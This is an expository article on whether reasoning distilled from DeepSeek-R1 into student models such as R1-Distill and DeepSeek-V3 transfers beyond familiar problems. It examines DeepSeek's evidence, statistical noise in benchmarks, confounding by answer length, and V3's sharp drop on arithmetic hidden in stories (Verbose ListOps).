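# Does reasoning distilled from a long-chain-of-thought model transfer flexibly or stay brittle?

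## How a student model is trained on a teacher's reasoning

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on the written reasoning of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make some continuations more likely than others. The practice became common after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and shows that reasoning to the user.

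The gains on mathematics and code can be large. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a student with only 1.5 billion weights solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. Researchers disagree about whether such a student has picked up a general way of working or has become good at problems that resemble its training problems.

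### What a long chain of thought looks like

A non-reasoning model, meaning a standard chat model, answers directly or after a few lines of working. Suppose the question is how many boxes a farm needs for 40 eggs if each box holds 6. A chat model might divide 40 by 6, round up and answer 7. A reasoning model would first write something like this (the example is invented):

> I need the number of boxes for 40 eggs, with 6 in each box. 40 divided by 6 is about 6.7, so that's 6 boxes. Wait, let me check. 6 boxes hold 36 eggs, which leaves 4 eggs without a box. So I shouldn't have rounded down. 7 boxes hold 42, and that's enough. Let me count up in sixes to be sure: 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42. The seventh box is the first to take me past 40. The answer is 7.

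This passage is a short example of a long chain of thought. Together with its problem, it forms a reasoning trace. The model makes an error, multiplies back to check its answer, finds eggs left over and corrects the mistake. Such checks and corrections are called verification and reflection patterns.

Real traces often run to thousands of words. One of R1's training examples concerns a competition problem that reduces to finding a whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The trace uses calculus to reach that equation, includes a comment that it looks too simple, and rechecks the derivation step by step. It then factors 289, gets n = 12 and substitutes 12 back in.

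Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's traces follow a regular order. The model defines the problem, breaks it down to reach an interim solution, and then reconsiders that solution several times before answering. Much of this reconsideration repeats earlier reasoning, which the researchers call rumination. A student that copies these traces copies the rumination too. It can also learn to write "wait" without doing the check that should follow, so counting such words only roughly measures what it has learned.

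### From a set of problems to a trained student

The process starts with a collection of problems whose answers are easy to check, such as math questions with known results or programming tasks with test cases.

Next, the teacher attempts each problem several times. Sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ, and some fail. The developers discard the failures, a step called rejection sampling. For R1's students, DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where no simple rule could be used to check an answer, another model compared it with a reference answer.

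Filtering traces by their final answer keeps those that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. It also skews the data towards problems the teacher finds manageable, since a problem it never solves contributes no traces. The skew can be strong. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) kept only problems that every version of a teacher could solve completely, which left between 1,015 and 2,261 of 4,000 candidates, depending on the teacher.

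The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the student more likely to produce the surviving traces token by token. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here x is a problem, y is the teacher's solution to it, D is the set of solutions that passed the filter, and θ stands for the student's weights. At each position t, the student takes the problem and the teacher's preceding tokens as input and assigns a probability to the teacher's next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the solution and averaged over D. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so training puts the most pressure on the student to change its predictions where it gave the teacher's tokens low probability.

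The formula has no term for whether the answer is right, so correctness affects training only through the filter. It also has no special term for the moment of insight. The word "wait" and the "7" at the end of the egg trace are each one term in the sum.

The same SFT loss also follows from an older form of distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives it by keeping only the token the teacher wrote and dropping the term that training cannot change. The student gets less information at each position, but the developer needs only the teacher's text, not its internal probabilities.

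### Long traces or short answers

DeepSeek's own students, the R1-Distill models, learned to write the whole trace. The training set held about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code, and about 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions. The mathematics examples averaged roughly 6,100 tokens and the code examples 7,400. The reasoning traces came from a checkpoint that preceded R1's final round of training. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, for two or three passes over the full set. It used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise the students' scores further.

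The other recipe trains a chat model to adopt the teacher's reasoning habits while still answering concisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this long-to-short distillation. A strong model reasons at length, and the student imitates high-quality solutions that are shorter and take less compute to generate. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model of December 2024, is an example. Its developers write in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that they wanted R1's accuracy without its overthinking and excessive length.

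A result about R1-Distill may not apply to DeepSeek-V3, even though both learned from R1. Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so the model can use its reasoning trace to work toward an answer. A student that writes 6,000 tokens can take a wrong turn, notice and start again, while one that answers in 500 has to get most of it right the first time. A high score for an R1-Distill model therefore reflects both what training changed in the weights and how much the model writes during the test.

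When a model can switch between a "thinking" mode and a direct-answer mode, training on a teacher's reasoning can make it think at length in both. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) examined a method in which one copy of a model, which sees a worked solution, teaches another copy that does not. The student always had thinking switched off. Turning thinking on in the teacher raised the student's direct-answer accuracy by 7.6 points for the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 28.9 for the largest. But the student's answers also grew to between 2.7 and 5.8 times the length of the original model's direct answers, close to what that model writes with thinking on, so the student had started to think at length in its direct-answer mode. Replacing the teacher's worked solution with one for a different problem changed accuracy by about 2 points at most, so the solutions contributed very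 little.

Gains from training with thinking off can also fail to carry over when thinking is switched on. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking off in both copies. With thinking switched on, both trained versions scored about 64% on AIME 2025, compared with 67% for the original model.

The students' weights also provide some evidence that, at least in small models, training on long reasoning has different effects from training on short answers. Kim and colleagues trained students of roughly half a billion to one billion weights on the same problems while gradually turning the teacher from a reasoning model into a short-answer one. The direction of the students' weight changes shifted most sharply around the point where the teacher stopped reasoning at length. The teacher's solutions also shortened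 most at that point, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning style from that of length. When the researchers deleted the component shared by the students trained on long traces, words such as "wait" and "recheck" appeared at most 10% as often as before.

### Whose text the student learns from

As described so far, both recipes use off-policy data, which is text that a different model wrote. On-policy data is text that the student writes during training. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means whatever produces the behaviour, which here is the model.

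The difference matters because the student always continues from the teacher's words during SFT but has to continue from its own in use. Suppose the teacher never rounds 6.7 down to 6. Then no trace shows what to do after that error, and a student that makes it is in a situation it wasn't trained on, where further mistakes become more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes this as compounding error, and *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise says that off-policy training does not teach the student to recover from its own mistakes. Traces that include corrections reduce the problem, but they only show how to correct the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes.

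In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher supplies a target at every token. Developers often run it after an off-policy stage. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), adding on-policy distillation after off-policy distillation raised the scores of a model with 8 billion weights on all six benchmarks, in one case from 42.8 to 65.5. The method was routine by 2026. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as models trained with it, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to merge several specialist models into one. R1-Distill models were trained by SFT alone, so they are a rather pure case of imitation by today's standards.

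Reinforcement learning (RL) also works on the student's own text, but it needs no teacher. The model attempts a problem and receives a reward, here mostly for a correct final answer. In the version that produced R1, the model writes 16 attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

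Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 fail, there is no correct attempt to compare with the wrong ones, so the model learns nothing from that question about getting the answer right.

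SFT and RL differ in who writes the text, in whether the signal arrives at every token or once per answer, and in whether wrong attempts are used. A difference between an SFT model and an RL model therefore doesn't by itself show that on-policy data, meaning text the student writes, caused it. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) raise this objection to much of the literature in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They ran distillation experiments that varied who wrote the text and kept the other settings fixed. Across three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text, though student-written text helped on harder variants of one arithmetic task. Whether RL as a whole generalises better than imitation is a larger dispute.

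### Four meanings of "transfer"

After a student model has trained on many problems like the one about eggs, "Does the skill transfer?" could refer to any of the following tests.

| What changes | The problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the details: a new problem of the same kind | How many 8-seat vans do 60 people need? | 8 |
| The subject | How many 6-volt batteries, connected in series, give at least 40 volts? | 7 |
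| The structure | Boxes now hold either 6 or 9 eggs. Can the farm pack exactly 40 eggs with every box full? | No |
| The surrounding text | Maria turned 12 on the day of the fair. She sold 15 jars of honey, lost a glove and went home to pack 40 eggs in boxes of 6 while her 3 dogs slept. How many boxes did she need? | 7 |

The vans need nothing new. Dividing and rounding up still works, and so does the habit of multiplying back to check.

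The battery problem uses the same arithmetic but also requires knowledge that voltages in series add up. A wrong answer might result from weak physics knowledge alone, and a right one might be due in large part to material the student was trained on long before distillation. Science scores after training on mathematics, the usual measure of cross-domain transfer, therefore always reflect both reasoning and subject knowledge.

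The old method of dividing and rounding up fails with boxes of 6 and 9, because any number of full boxes holds a multiple of 3, and 40 isn't one. A student that doesn't recognize this as a different kind of problem will divide, round up, check its multiplication, find it correct and still have the wrong answer.

The problem about Maria's eggs adds irrelevant story details to the original problem but requires the same reasoning. The student has to find the two numbers that matter and ignore the 12, the 15 and the 3. This is easy in four lines of text but much harder in ten thousand words.

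A student could pass the battery test and fail the story test, so reports of "good transfer" and "poor transfer" may both be right about their own experiments. The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't help much, because it covers any test material that differs from the training material. In *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, Silvestri and Cetin (2026) used only school word problems to train a model to answer correctly from reasoning cut off partway. They then tested it on three out-of-distribution sets with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose from 26% to 39% on competition mathematics, and from 9.9% to 13.5% on Dolci Math, a mathematics set that was much harder for the model. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to hit a target, accuracy went from 43.9% to 44.4%.

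## What DeepSeek-V3 took from R1, and how the gain was reported

DeepSeek-V3 learned from R1 indirectly. DeepSeek trained expert models partly on R1's long traces, used those models to generate shorter solutions, and then trained V3 on them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the procedure in a few paragraphs and supports it with one experiment, which used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5.

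### From R1's traces to V3's training data

V3's teacher was an internal version of R1. According to the review *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 on top of V3, so the teacher must have been an earlier version. DeepSeek's comparison tables for V3 don't include the teacher's scores, so it's hard to tell how much of the teacher's ability V3 gained.

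To get R1's accuracy in shorter responses, DeepSeek trained an expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, code or general reasoning, using SFT and then RL. Each problem supplied two SFT examples. One paired the problem with its original response, presumably in the usual concise format. The other paired it with R1's response and began with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) that asked for reflection and verification.

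For the egg problem, the first training example contains the question and a two-line answer (40 divided by 6 is about 6.7, so 7 boxes). The second contains an instruction to check the work, the same question, and the long trace with "wait" in the middle. After SFT on thousands of such pairs, the expert can write in either style, depending on whether the prompt includes the instruction.

RL then blended the two styles. DeepSeek sampled the expert's answers at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens appear more often. Without the instruction, the expert would mostly write the short solution, but at high temperature it would sometimes include a check of the kind it had learned from R1. DeepSeek doesn't explain why this works, but attempts with a well-placed check are probably right more often, so the reward would make such checks more common. DeepSeek reports that after hundreds of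 RL steps, the expert used R1's patterns even without the instruction.

Finally the experts wrote solutions, DeepSeek selected among them by rejection sampling, and V3 trained on the survivors for two passes.

R1's habits could therefore be lost at any of several stages before they reached V3, and the RL stage favoured habits that helped with the experts' own problems. A habit that rarely helps with competition mathematics, such as checking whether a question that looks familiar really is, might have been lost there even if it would be valuable elsewhere. Nobody has published a test of this for V3, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that V3 inherited R1's whole way of working.

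### The rest of V3's training

Only the reasoning portion of DeepSeek-V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples was distilled from R1. It covered mathematics, competition code and logic puzzles. For the rest, such as creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. If V3 does well on a logic puzzle in a later test of transfer, that may be because it trained on similar ones.

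DeepSeek then trained V3 itself with RL, using prompts from coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. It used fixed rules to grade answers to mathematics problems with a definite result, and test cases to grade code. For free-form answers, it used a reward model trained from V3's own fine-tuned checkpoints.

RL of this kind can produce checking habits without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by RL without first giving it worked examples to imitate. Xiong and colleagues describe how it learned to go back and re-evaluate its initial approach. If V3 stops to check a result, the habit might therefore come from R1 by way of the experts or from V3's own RL. Testing a version of V3 with one of these removed would help to identify the source, but DeepSeek's published comparison used a different model.

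### One experiment, on an older model

V3 scored 90.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and DeepSeek presented its mathematics results as a sign of how well distillation works. The runner-up, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 80.0%, but V3 was already ahead before post-training. Its base model solved 61.6% of the larger MATH benchmark, compared with 54.4% for Qwen's. Some of V3's lead probably comes from its size and pre-training, so the score alone can't establish how well distillation works.

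The V2.5 experiment is better evidence because it holds the starting model fixed. V2.5 has 236 billion weights, about a third as many as V3. DeepSeek trained one version on short reasoning data and another on the experts' solutions, then tested both on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark | Short reasoning data | Experts' solutions | Gain in accuracy | Increase in length |
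|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 31.1%, 718 tokens | 37.4%, 783 tokens | 6.3 points | 9% |
| MATH-500 | 74.6%, 769 tokens | 83.2%, 1,510 tokens | 8.6 points | 96% |

DeepSeek gives no error bars, but one can estimate them. If the 500 problems are a random sample of similar problems and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.746\times0.254}{500}+\frac{0.832\times0.168}{500}}\approx 0.026$$

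or about 2.6 points. The gain of 8.6 points is then roughly 3.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 13.6 points. Two equally good models would differ by that much less than once in a thousand tries.

Assuming independence is probably too cautious. Both versions attempted the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A problem-by-problem comparison would account for this and probably give a smaller error, but DeepSeek published only the totals.

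However, the calculation does not account for randomness in training. DeepSeek reports one model per condition, and retraining with the examples in a different order might change the score by a point or two. The V2.5 released in September 2024 scored 29.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the short-data version in this experiment scored 31.1%, so two versions of V2.5 can differ by about two points without any distillation from R1.

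It's also unclear how many test runs each figure is based on. DeepSeek's settings specify greedy decoding for MATH-500, in which the model always picks the most probable token, and this suggests a single run. But according to the caption of the main results table, any benchmark with fewer than 1,000 problems was run several times at varying temperatures. Some MATH-500 scores in that table, such as 56.3%, must be averages, because each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 points and a single run can only score a multiple of that.

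The LiveCodeBench gain is much less certain. DeepSeek's settings give the dates of the problems (August to November 2024) but not how many there were. By the same calculation, a gain of 6.3 points would need about 450 problems to reach two standard errors, and with 100 problems it would be less than one standard error.

Even the solid 8.6-point gain on MATH-500 can be credited only to the whole expert pipeline. The expert models had gone through hundreds of RL steps before generating their solutions, and DeepSeek then filtered those solutions. Isolating R1's share would require a third version of V2.5, trained on solutions from experts with the same RL and filtering but no exposure to R1 traces.

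### How much could longer answers explain?

The version trained on the experts' solutions gave answers almost twice as long on MATH-500. Longer answers can raise accuracy, so another version of V2.5 that wrote 1,500 tokens per answer might also have improved, whatever data it was trained on. DeepSeek called the added length a trade-off and says it chose V3's distillation settings to balance accuracy against length.

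Longer outputs can raise a model's scores substantially. DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, can answer with or without a long chain of thought using the same weights. Its model card lists 66.3% on AIME 2024 without thinking and 93.1% with it, and 56.4% and 74.8% on LiveCodeBench. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two modes are only two points apart. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 24% of AIME 2024 in its direct mode, with an average of 4,062 tokens, and 63% in its thinking mode, with an average of 11,394.

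A gain of 8.6 points is well within that range. But these comparisons don't isolate length either. The developers trained both models to write differently in the two modes, so the outputs differ in kind as well as length. AIME is also a much harder test than MATH-500.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) sorted the answers of many reasoning models by length and found that longer answers were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. This held even for answers that finished well before the token limit. Models tend to write longer answers to hard problems, so the pattern doesn't mean that extra text causes errors.

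On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose by 6.3 points with only 9% more text. This is some evidence that the improvement doesn't come from length alone, but it is also the gain that could be noise.

A model that learned to check its work would have to write longer answers. In the egg problem, multiplying 6 by 6 and counting the leftover eggs adds a line or two. The effect of length therefore can't simply be subtracted from the gain, and a fair test would ask whether the added text does something that other added text wouldn't. DeepSeek could have asked the short-data version to recheck every answer until it used about as many tokens, or cut the distilled version off at around 770 tokens. It could also have counted how often a check turned a wrong answer into a right one. It reports none of these, so length might account for anything from a small part of the MATH-500 gain to nearly all of it.

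### DeepSeek's claims and its measurements

The experiment supports the conclusion that V2.5 got better at competition mathematics, and perhaps at contest programming, after training on the experts' solutions. DeepSeek makes a broader claim in its introduction, that the pipeline "elegantly incorporates the verification and reflection patterns of R1" into V3 and notably improves V3's reasoning. But the results include no count of such patterns in V3's answers and no score for a V3 trained without them.

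DeepSeek was more careful about transfer. It wrote that its work so far had focused on mathematics and code, that the approach "shows potential for broader applications across various task domains", and that exploring those domains was left to future research. This expresses a hope that the approach will transfer generally and is not evidence that it does.

Both benchmarks in the experiment cover subjects that were in the training data. Of the egg problems, they are most like the one about vans, because they ask a familiar kind of question with new details, but they are much harder. DeepSeek did not compare the two versions of V2.5 on problems with an altered structure or irrelevant text, or on logic puzzles, although V3's training data included puzzles. Verbose ListOps, the benchmark that hides arithmetic in long stories, did not yet exist.

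V3 itself did well on some long-document tests, including LongBench v2, where it scored 48.7%, the best of the seven models in DeepSeek's comparison. Again, there is no V3 without distillation to compare it with, so R1 may have had nothing to do with that score.

DeepSeek listed broader evaluation among its plans for future work, because optimizing for a fixed set of benchmarks "may create a misleading impression of the model capabilities".

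### Small tests and single runs

MATH-500 is a large test by the standards of this literature. Many claims about reasoning models rest on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how unstable such scores are. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens sampled. Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. Changing the evaluation software left one R1-Distill model at 26.6% but lowered another student model, s1.1-7B, from 22.2% to 17.7%. The researchers recommend running small tests at least ten times and reporting the mean and the spread.

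With this much noise, a lucky run can look like a real gain. OpenRS is a family of models made by applying RL to the smallest R1-Distill student, and its developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the models over ten seeds and found no statistically significant improvement.

Distillation itself held up well. The smallest R1-Distill student averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 in their re-test, almost exactly the 28.9% that DeepSeek had reported. They also re-tested students that other groups had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on reasoning traces:

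| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting point) | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| s1.1 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% |
| Bespoke Stratos | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% |
| OpenThinker | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |
| OpenThinker2 | 53.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% |

The AIME 2025 column is a partial check for contamination (test problems or close copies of them in the training data), because newer problems have had less time to leak. OpenThinker gained 18.2 points over its starting score on the 2024 test and 18.7 on the 2025 test, so its improvement can't come mainly from remembering answers to the older problems.

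Contamination is a fairly small concern for DeepSeek's own experiment because it would affect both versions. The MATH problems date from 2021, and V2.5's pre-training data may well have included some of them. This would raise both scores and mostly cancel out of the difference, unless the experts' solutions introduced more copies.

OpenThinker2 is more troubling because it did far better than its predecessor on AIME but worse on MATH-500 and on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, where its score fell from 55.6% to 46.9%. Its developers had left MATH-500 and OlympiadBench out of their announcement. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting caused by the developers choosing training data that helped on the tests they were watching. If so, a student model can get worse on one mathematics test while improving on another, even if nobody changes the subject or restructures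 the problems.

The re-tests leave little doubt that fine-tuning on reasoning traces raises mathematics scores. The researchers' claim that these gains generalize applies only from one mathematics test to another, because all six of their benchmarks test mathematics.

Output limits are another source of unfair comparisons. DeepSeek allowed each model in V3's evaluation at most 8,192 tokens, but allowed the R1-Distill students 32,768 in theirs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced the R1-Distill models' scores because the models hit the limit before reaching an answer. The limit matters little for a chat model that averages 1,500 tokens, so an R1-Distill student's measured advantage over a chat model depends partly on the output limit.

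### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek kept using expert models but soon stopped trying to fit R1's reasoning into a model that only gives short answers. In August 2025 it announced V3.1 as "one model, two modes". A marker at the start of the reply determines whether the model reasons at length before answering.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a pipeline developed directly from V3's. DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and logical reasoning, and then used the specialists to write training data for the final model. Different models wrote the long reasoning and the direct answers. Models trained on this data scored only slightly below the specialists, and further RL eliminated the difference. This is good evidence that distillation can pass on most of a specialist's skill within its own domain, at least when teacher and student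 start from the same base model, as they did here.

DeepSeek (2026) released V4 as a preview in April. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, users of this model can also turn thinking off or choose between two levels of it, and on-policy distillation has entirely replaced the RL stage in which V3.2 learned all its tasks together. In September 2026 DeepSeek merged the fast, expert and image modes of its app into one that adjusts to the difficulty of the question, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *DeepSeek快速、专家、识图模式合并升级，V4.1 Flash最快今日发布* (2026).

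Distillation results are harder to interpret when the student model has both a thinking and a non-thinking mode. If a student trained with thinking switched off starts to think at length anyway, as in the Qwen3 self-distillation experiment, its higher scores may come from an ability it already had rather than from the teacher. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives this as the reason for using only Qwen3 base models as students, which haven't had the training that creates the two modes. DeepSeek's 2024 experiment doesn't have this problem, because V2.5 had no thinking mode to reactivate.

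## The view that the skill is brittle: arithmetic hidden in a story

DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation only on mathematics and programming problems in their usual form. *Context Is Not Comprehension* (Pan and Williams, 2025) tested V3 and nine other models on simple arithmetic hidden in long stories. V3 solved 93.7% of the problems in bare notation but 25.1% in story form. Pan and Williams inferred that V3 acquired its reasoning through distillation as a specialised skill, which doesn't carry over when the same kind of problem looks different.

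V3's reasoning data could plausibly cause this brittleness, because its mathematics, code and logic problems are usually easy to recognize as such. A student could learn to work step by step whenever it meets an equation or a contest problem without learning to look for the same problem in ordinary prose.

### From a bare expression to a story

The arithmetic comes from *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018), a set of problems created to test whether neural networks can work out the nested structure of a sequence. Each problem applies an operation such as MAX (take the largest value) or MIN (take the smallest) to a list of single digits, and any item in the list can be another operation. *Ordered Memory* (2019) gives an example equivalent to MAX(2, 9, MIN(4, 7), 0). MIN(4, 7) is 4, which leaves MAX(2, 9, 4, 0), so the answer is 9.

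Each step in a long ListOps problem is easy, but it is hard to keep track of which numbers belong to which operation. Nangia and Bowman expected the problems to be trivial for a model given this structure. Their training problems had an average depth of 9.6 levels. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, failed on them, while a network that followed the tree of operations succeeded. A year later, the network in *Ordered Memory*, which was designed for nested structure and trained on ListOps, scored 99.9%. A near-perfect score on bare ListOps can therefore come from a very narrow skill.

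Verbose ListOps (VLO) turns such expressions into stories. Pan and Williams use the example MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4). In bare form, 2 plus 1 is 3, the larger of 3 and 4 is 4, and that is the answer. A story version might go like this (the wording is invented):

> Maria carried two jars of honey up from the cellar and found one more behind the stove. She put them together on the shelf and called them the winter store. It rained all week, and the road to the mill was under water. When it cleared, her brother came home with four jars from the miller. The fair allowed each family to enter one lot, so Maria compared the winter store with the miller's jars and entered the larger lot. How many jars did she enter?

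The number 3 never appears in the story, which refers to it only as "the winter store". A reader has to notice that the first sentence describes a sum, work it out, connect the result with the name, and remember it until the name returns. The parts of this problem are four sentences apart, but in VLO they may be thousands of words apart.

Pan and Williams generated the stories automatically. A program produces a nested expression and calculates its intermediate results and final value, so the correct answer is known before the story is written. A language model then turns the operations into events, replaces the intermediate results with names, and adds surrounding narrative that doesn't change the answer. The test had 1,000 samples of about 10,000 tokens each. Since the stories were new, no model could have memorised the answers. Pan and Williams also excluded chain-of-thought prompting,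 which instructs a model to work through the problem step by step.

### The scores and the argument from them

The table shows six of the ten models. R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini are reasoning models, while V3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick are chat models. The last column is the story score divided by the bare score.

| Model | Bare expressions | Stories | Drop in points | Share retained |
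|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.3% | 44.7 | 55% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 48.1% | 51.9 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% | 57.2 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 93.7% | 25.1% | 68.6 | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.2% | 32.0% | 15.2 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% | 6.4 | 83% |

On bare expressions, V3 scored close to the reasoning models and far ahead of the other two chat models, but on stories it came last of the ten models. The stories can't simply be unreadable for chat models, because the other two solved more of them despite being much worse at the arithmetic. V3 also lost a larger share of its score than R1, the model it learned from, when the expressions were turned into stories. A general habit of breaking a problem into parts and checking each one should have helped with the stories too, so it seems more likely that V3 learned a skill it applies to formal notation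 but not to prose.

V3 is unlikely to have come last by chance. It trails GPT-4.1 by 7.1 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2 points if each model attempted all 1,000 stories.

But V3's score on bare expressions is more unusual than its score on stories. The three chat models are within about 7 points of each other on stories, while on bare expressions V3 leads Maverick by 46.5 points and GPT-4.1 by 55.1. GPT-4.1 scored only 38.6 on bare expressions, so it couldn't have dropped 68.6 points as V3 did. Explaining V3's drop therefore largely means explaining why it did so well on bare expressions.

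Distillation is one possible explanation. If it is correct, Pan and Williams would be right that the added skill is specialised, even if it did no harm to V3's reading of stories. Another possible explanation is V3's own RL. A third is that V3 tends to write out its working on anything that looks like arithmetic, which might come from either distillation or RL.

V3's skill may be narrow, but it extends beyond ListOps to at least one other kind of formal exercise. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a computational-reasoning score of 87.4 for V3, compared with 72.2 for R1, 58.7 for GPT-4.1 and 39.1 for Maverick. V3 beat R1, its teacher, by 15 points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if V3 simply had a reduced copy of R1's ability. R1 may have lost points by reasoning for too long. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 has a best range of reasoning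 length for each mathematics problem and becomes substantially less accurate beyond it. Alternatively, V3 may owe much of this skill to training unrelated to R1.

### R1 loses more than half its score too

R1's score fell from 98.4% to 41.2%. R1 learned to reason mainly through RL, so a drop this large is not limited to models that learned by imitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also lost about half their scores. Part of V3's drop must therefore come from whatever makes these stories hard for every model.

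That leaves the extra 11.4 points by which V3 fell further than R1. Whether this is a real difference depends on the scale. Percentage points treat a fall from 98 to 88 as equal to one from 50 to 40, although the first multiplies the number of errors by six and the second by only 1.2. An alternative is to compare the odds of a correct answer, which for a score p are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

V3's odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 44, from about 14.9 on bare expressions to 0.34 on stories. R1's fell by a factor of 88, from 61.5 to 0.70, so the teacher had the larger drop on this scale. A few more or fewer mistakes would change R1's factor substantially, because R1 got only 1.6% of the bare expressions wrong. If it had got 2.6% wrong, the factor would be about 53, still larger than V3's.

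Neither scale is obviously right, so an argument that V3 is more brittle than R1 should hold on both. This one holds only when results are counted in points or in share retained.

A story score also makes small differences in reliability look large, because one mistake anywhere can spoil the final answer. Suppose each story contained eight operations, each mistake was fatal, and mistakes were independent of one another. If q is the chance of getting one operation right, the expected score is

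$$p = q^8$$

If each problem took eight operations and mistakes were independent, V3's 25.1% would correspond to 84% accuracy per operation, GPT-4.1's score to 87% and R1's to 90%. V3 would still be the worst of the three, but the gap is too small to suggest that the others can reason and V3 can't. The same calculation puts V3 at about 99% per operation on bare expressions, so its accuracy still falls steeply when the arithmetic is hidden in a story. Eight is only an illustrative number, and real mistakes aren't independent.

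Some mistakes still lead to the right answer. In the honey story, a model that ignored the winter store and gave the largest number it had seen would correctly answer 4. If the three numbers in MAX(SUM(a, b), c) are random digits from 1 to 9, this shortcut works for 120 of the 729 combinations, or about one in six. The odds differ for longer expressions, but any model may get some answers right by luck, and those answers make up a larger share of a low score than of a high one.

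### What R1 can and can't rule out

Two of V3's design features might seem to explain its trouble with stories, since either could conceivably make it harder to carry a result across a long text. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a fraction of its weights, and DeepSeek trained it with multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict further ahead than the next token.

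R1 has the same design, because DeepSeek built it on V3's base model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists both at 671 billion weights, with 37 billion used for each token. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists the same attention layout and 128,000-token context limit for both. The design therefore can't explain the 16.1-point gap between R1 and V3 on stories, though it could contribute to the drop that they share.

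The length of the stories alone is unlikely to explain V3's errors. The stories take up less than a tenth of its context window, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows strong recall at up to 128,000 tokens on a "needle in a haystack" test, where a model has to find one planted piece of information in a long text. But the question in that kind of test indicates roughly what to look for, while a VLO question about the larger lot of honey gives little hint that two jars from the cellar matter. A better check would use VLO's own stories and ask V3 to list the relevant quantities without combining them.

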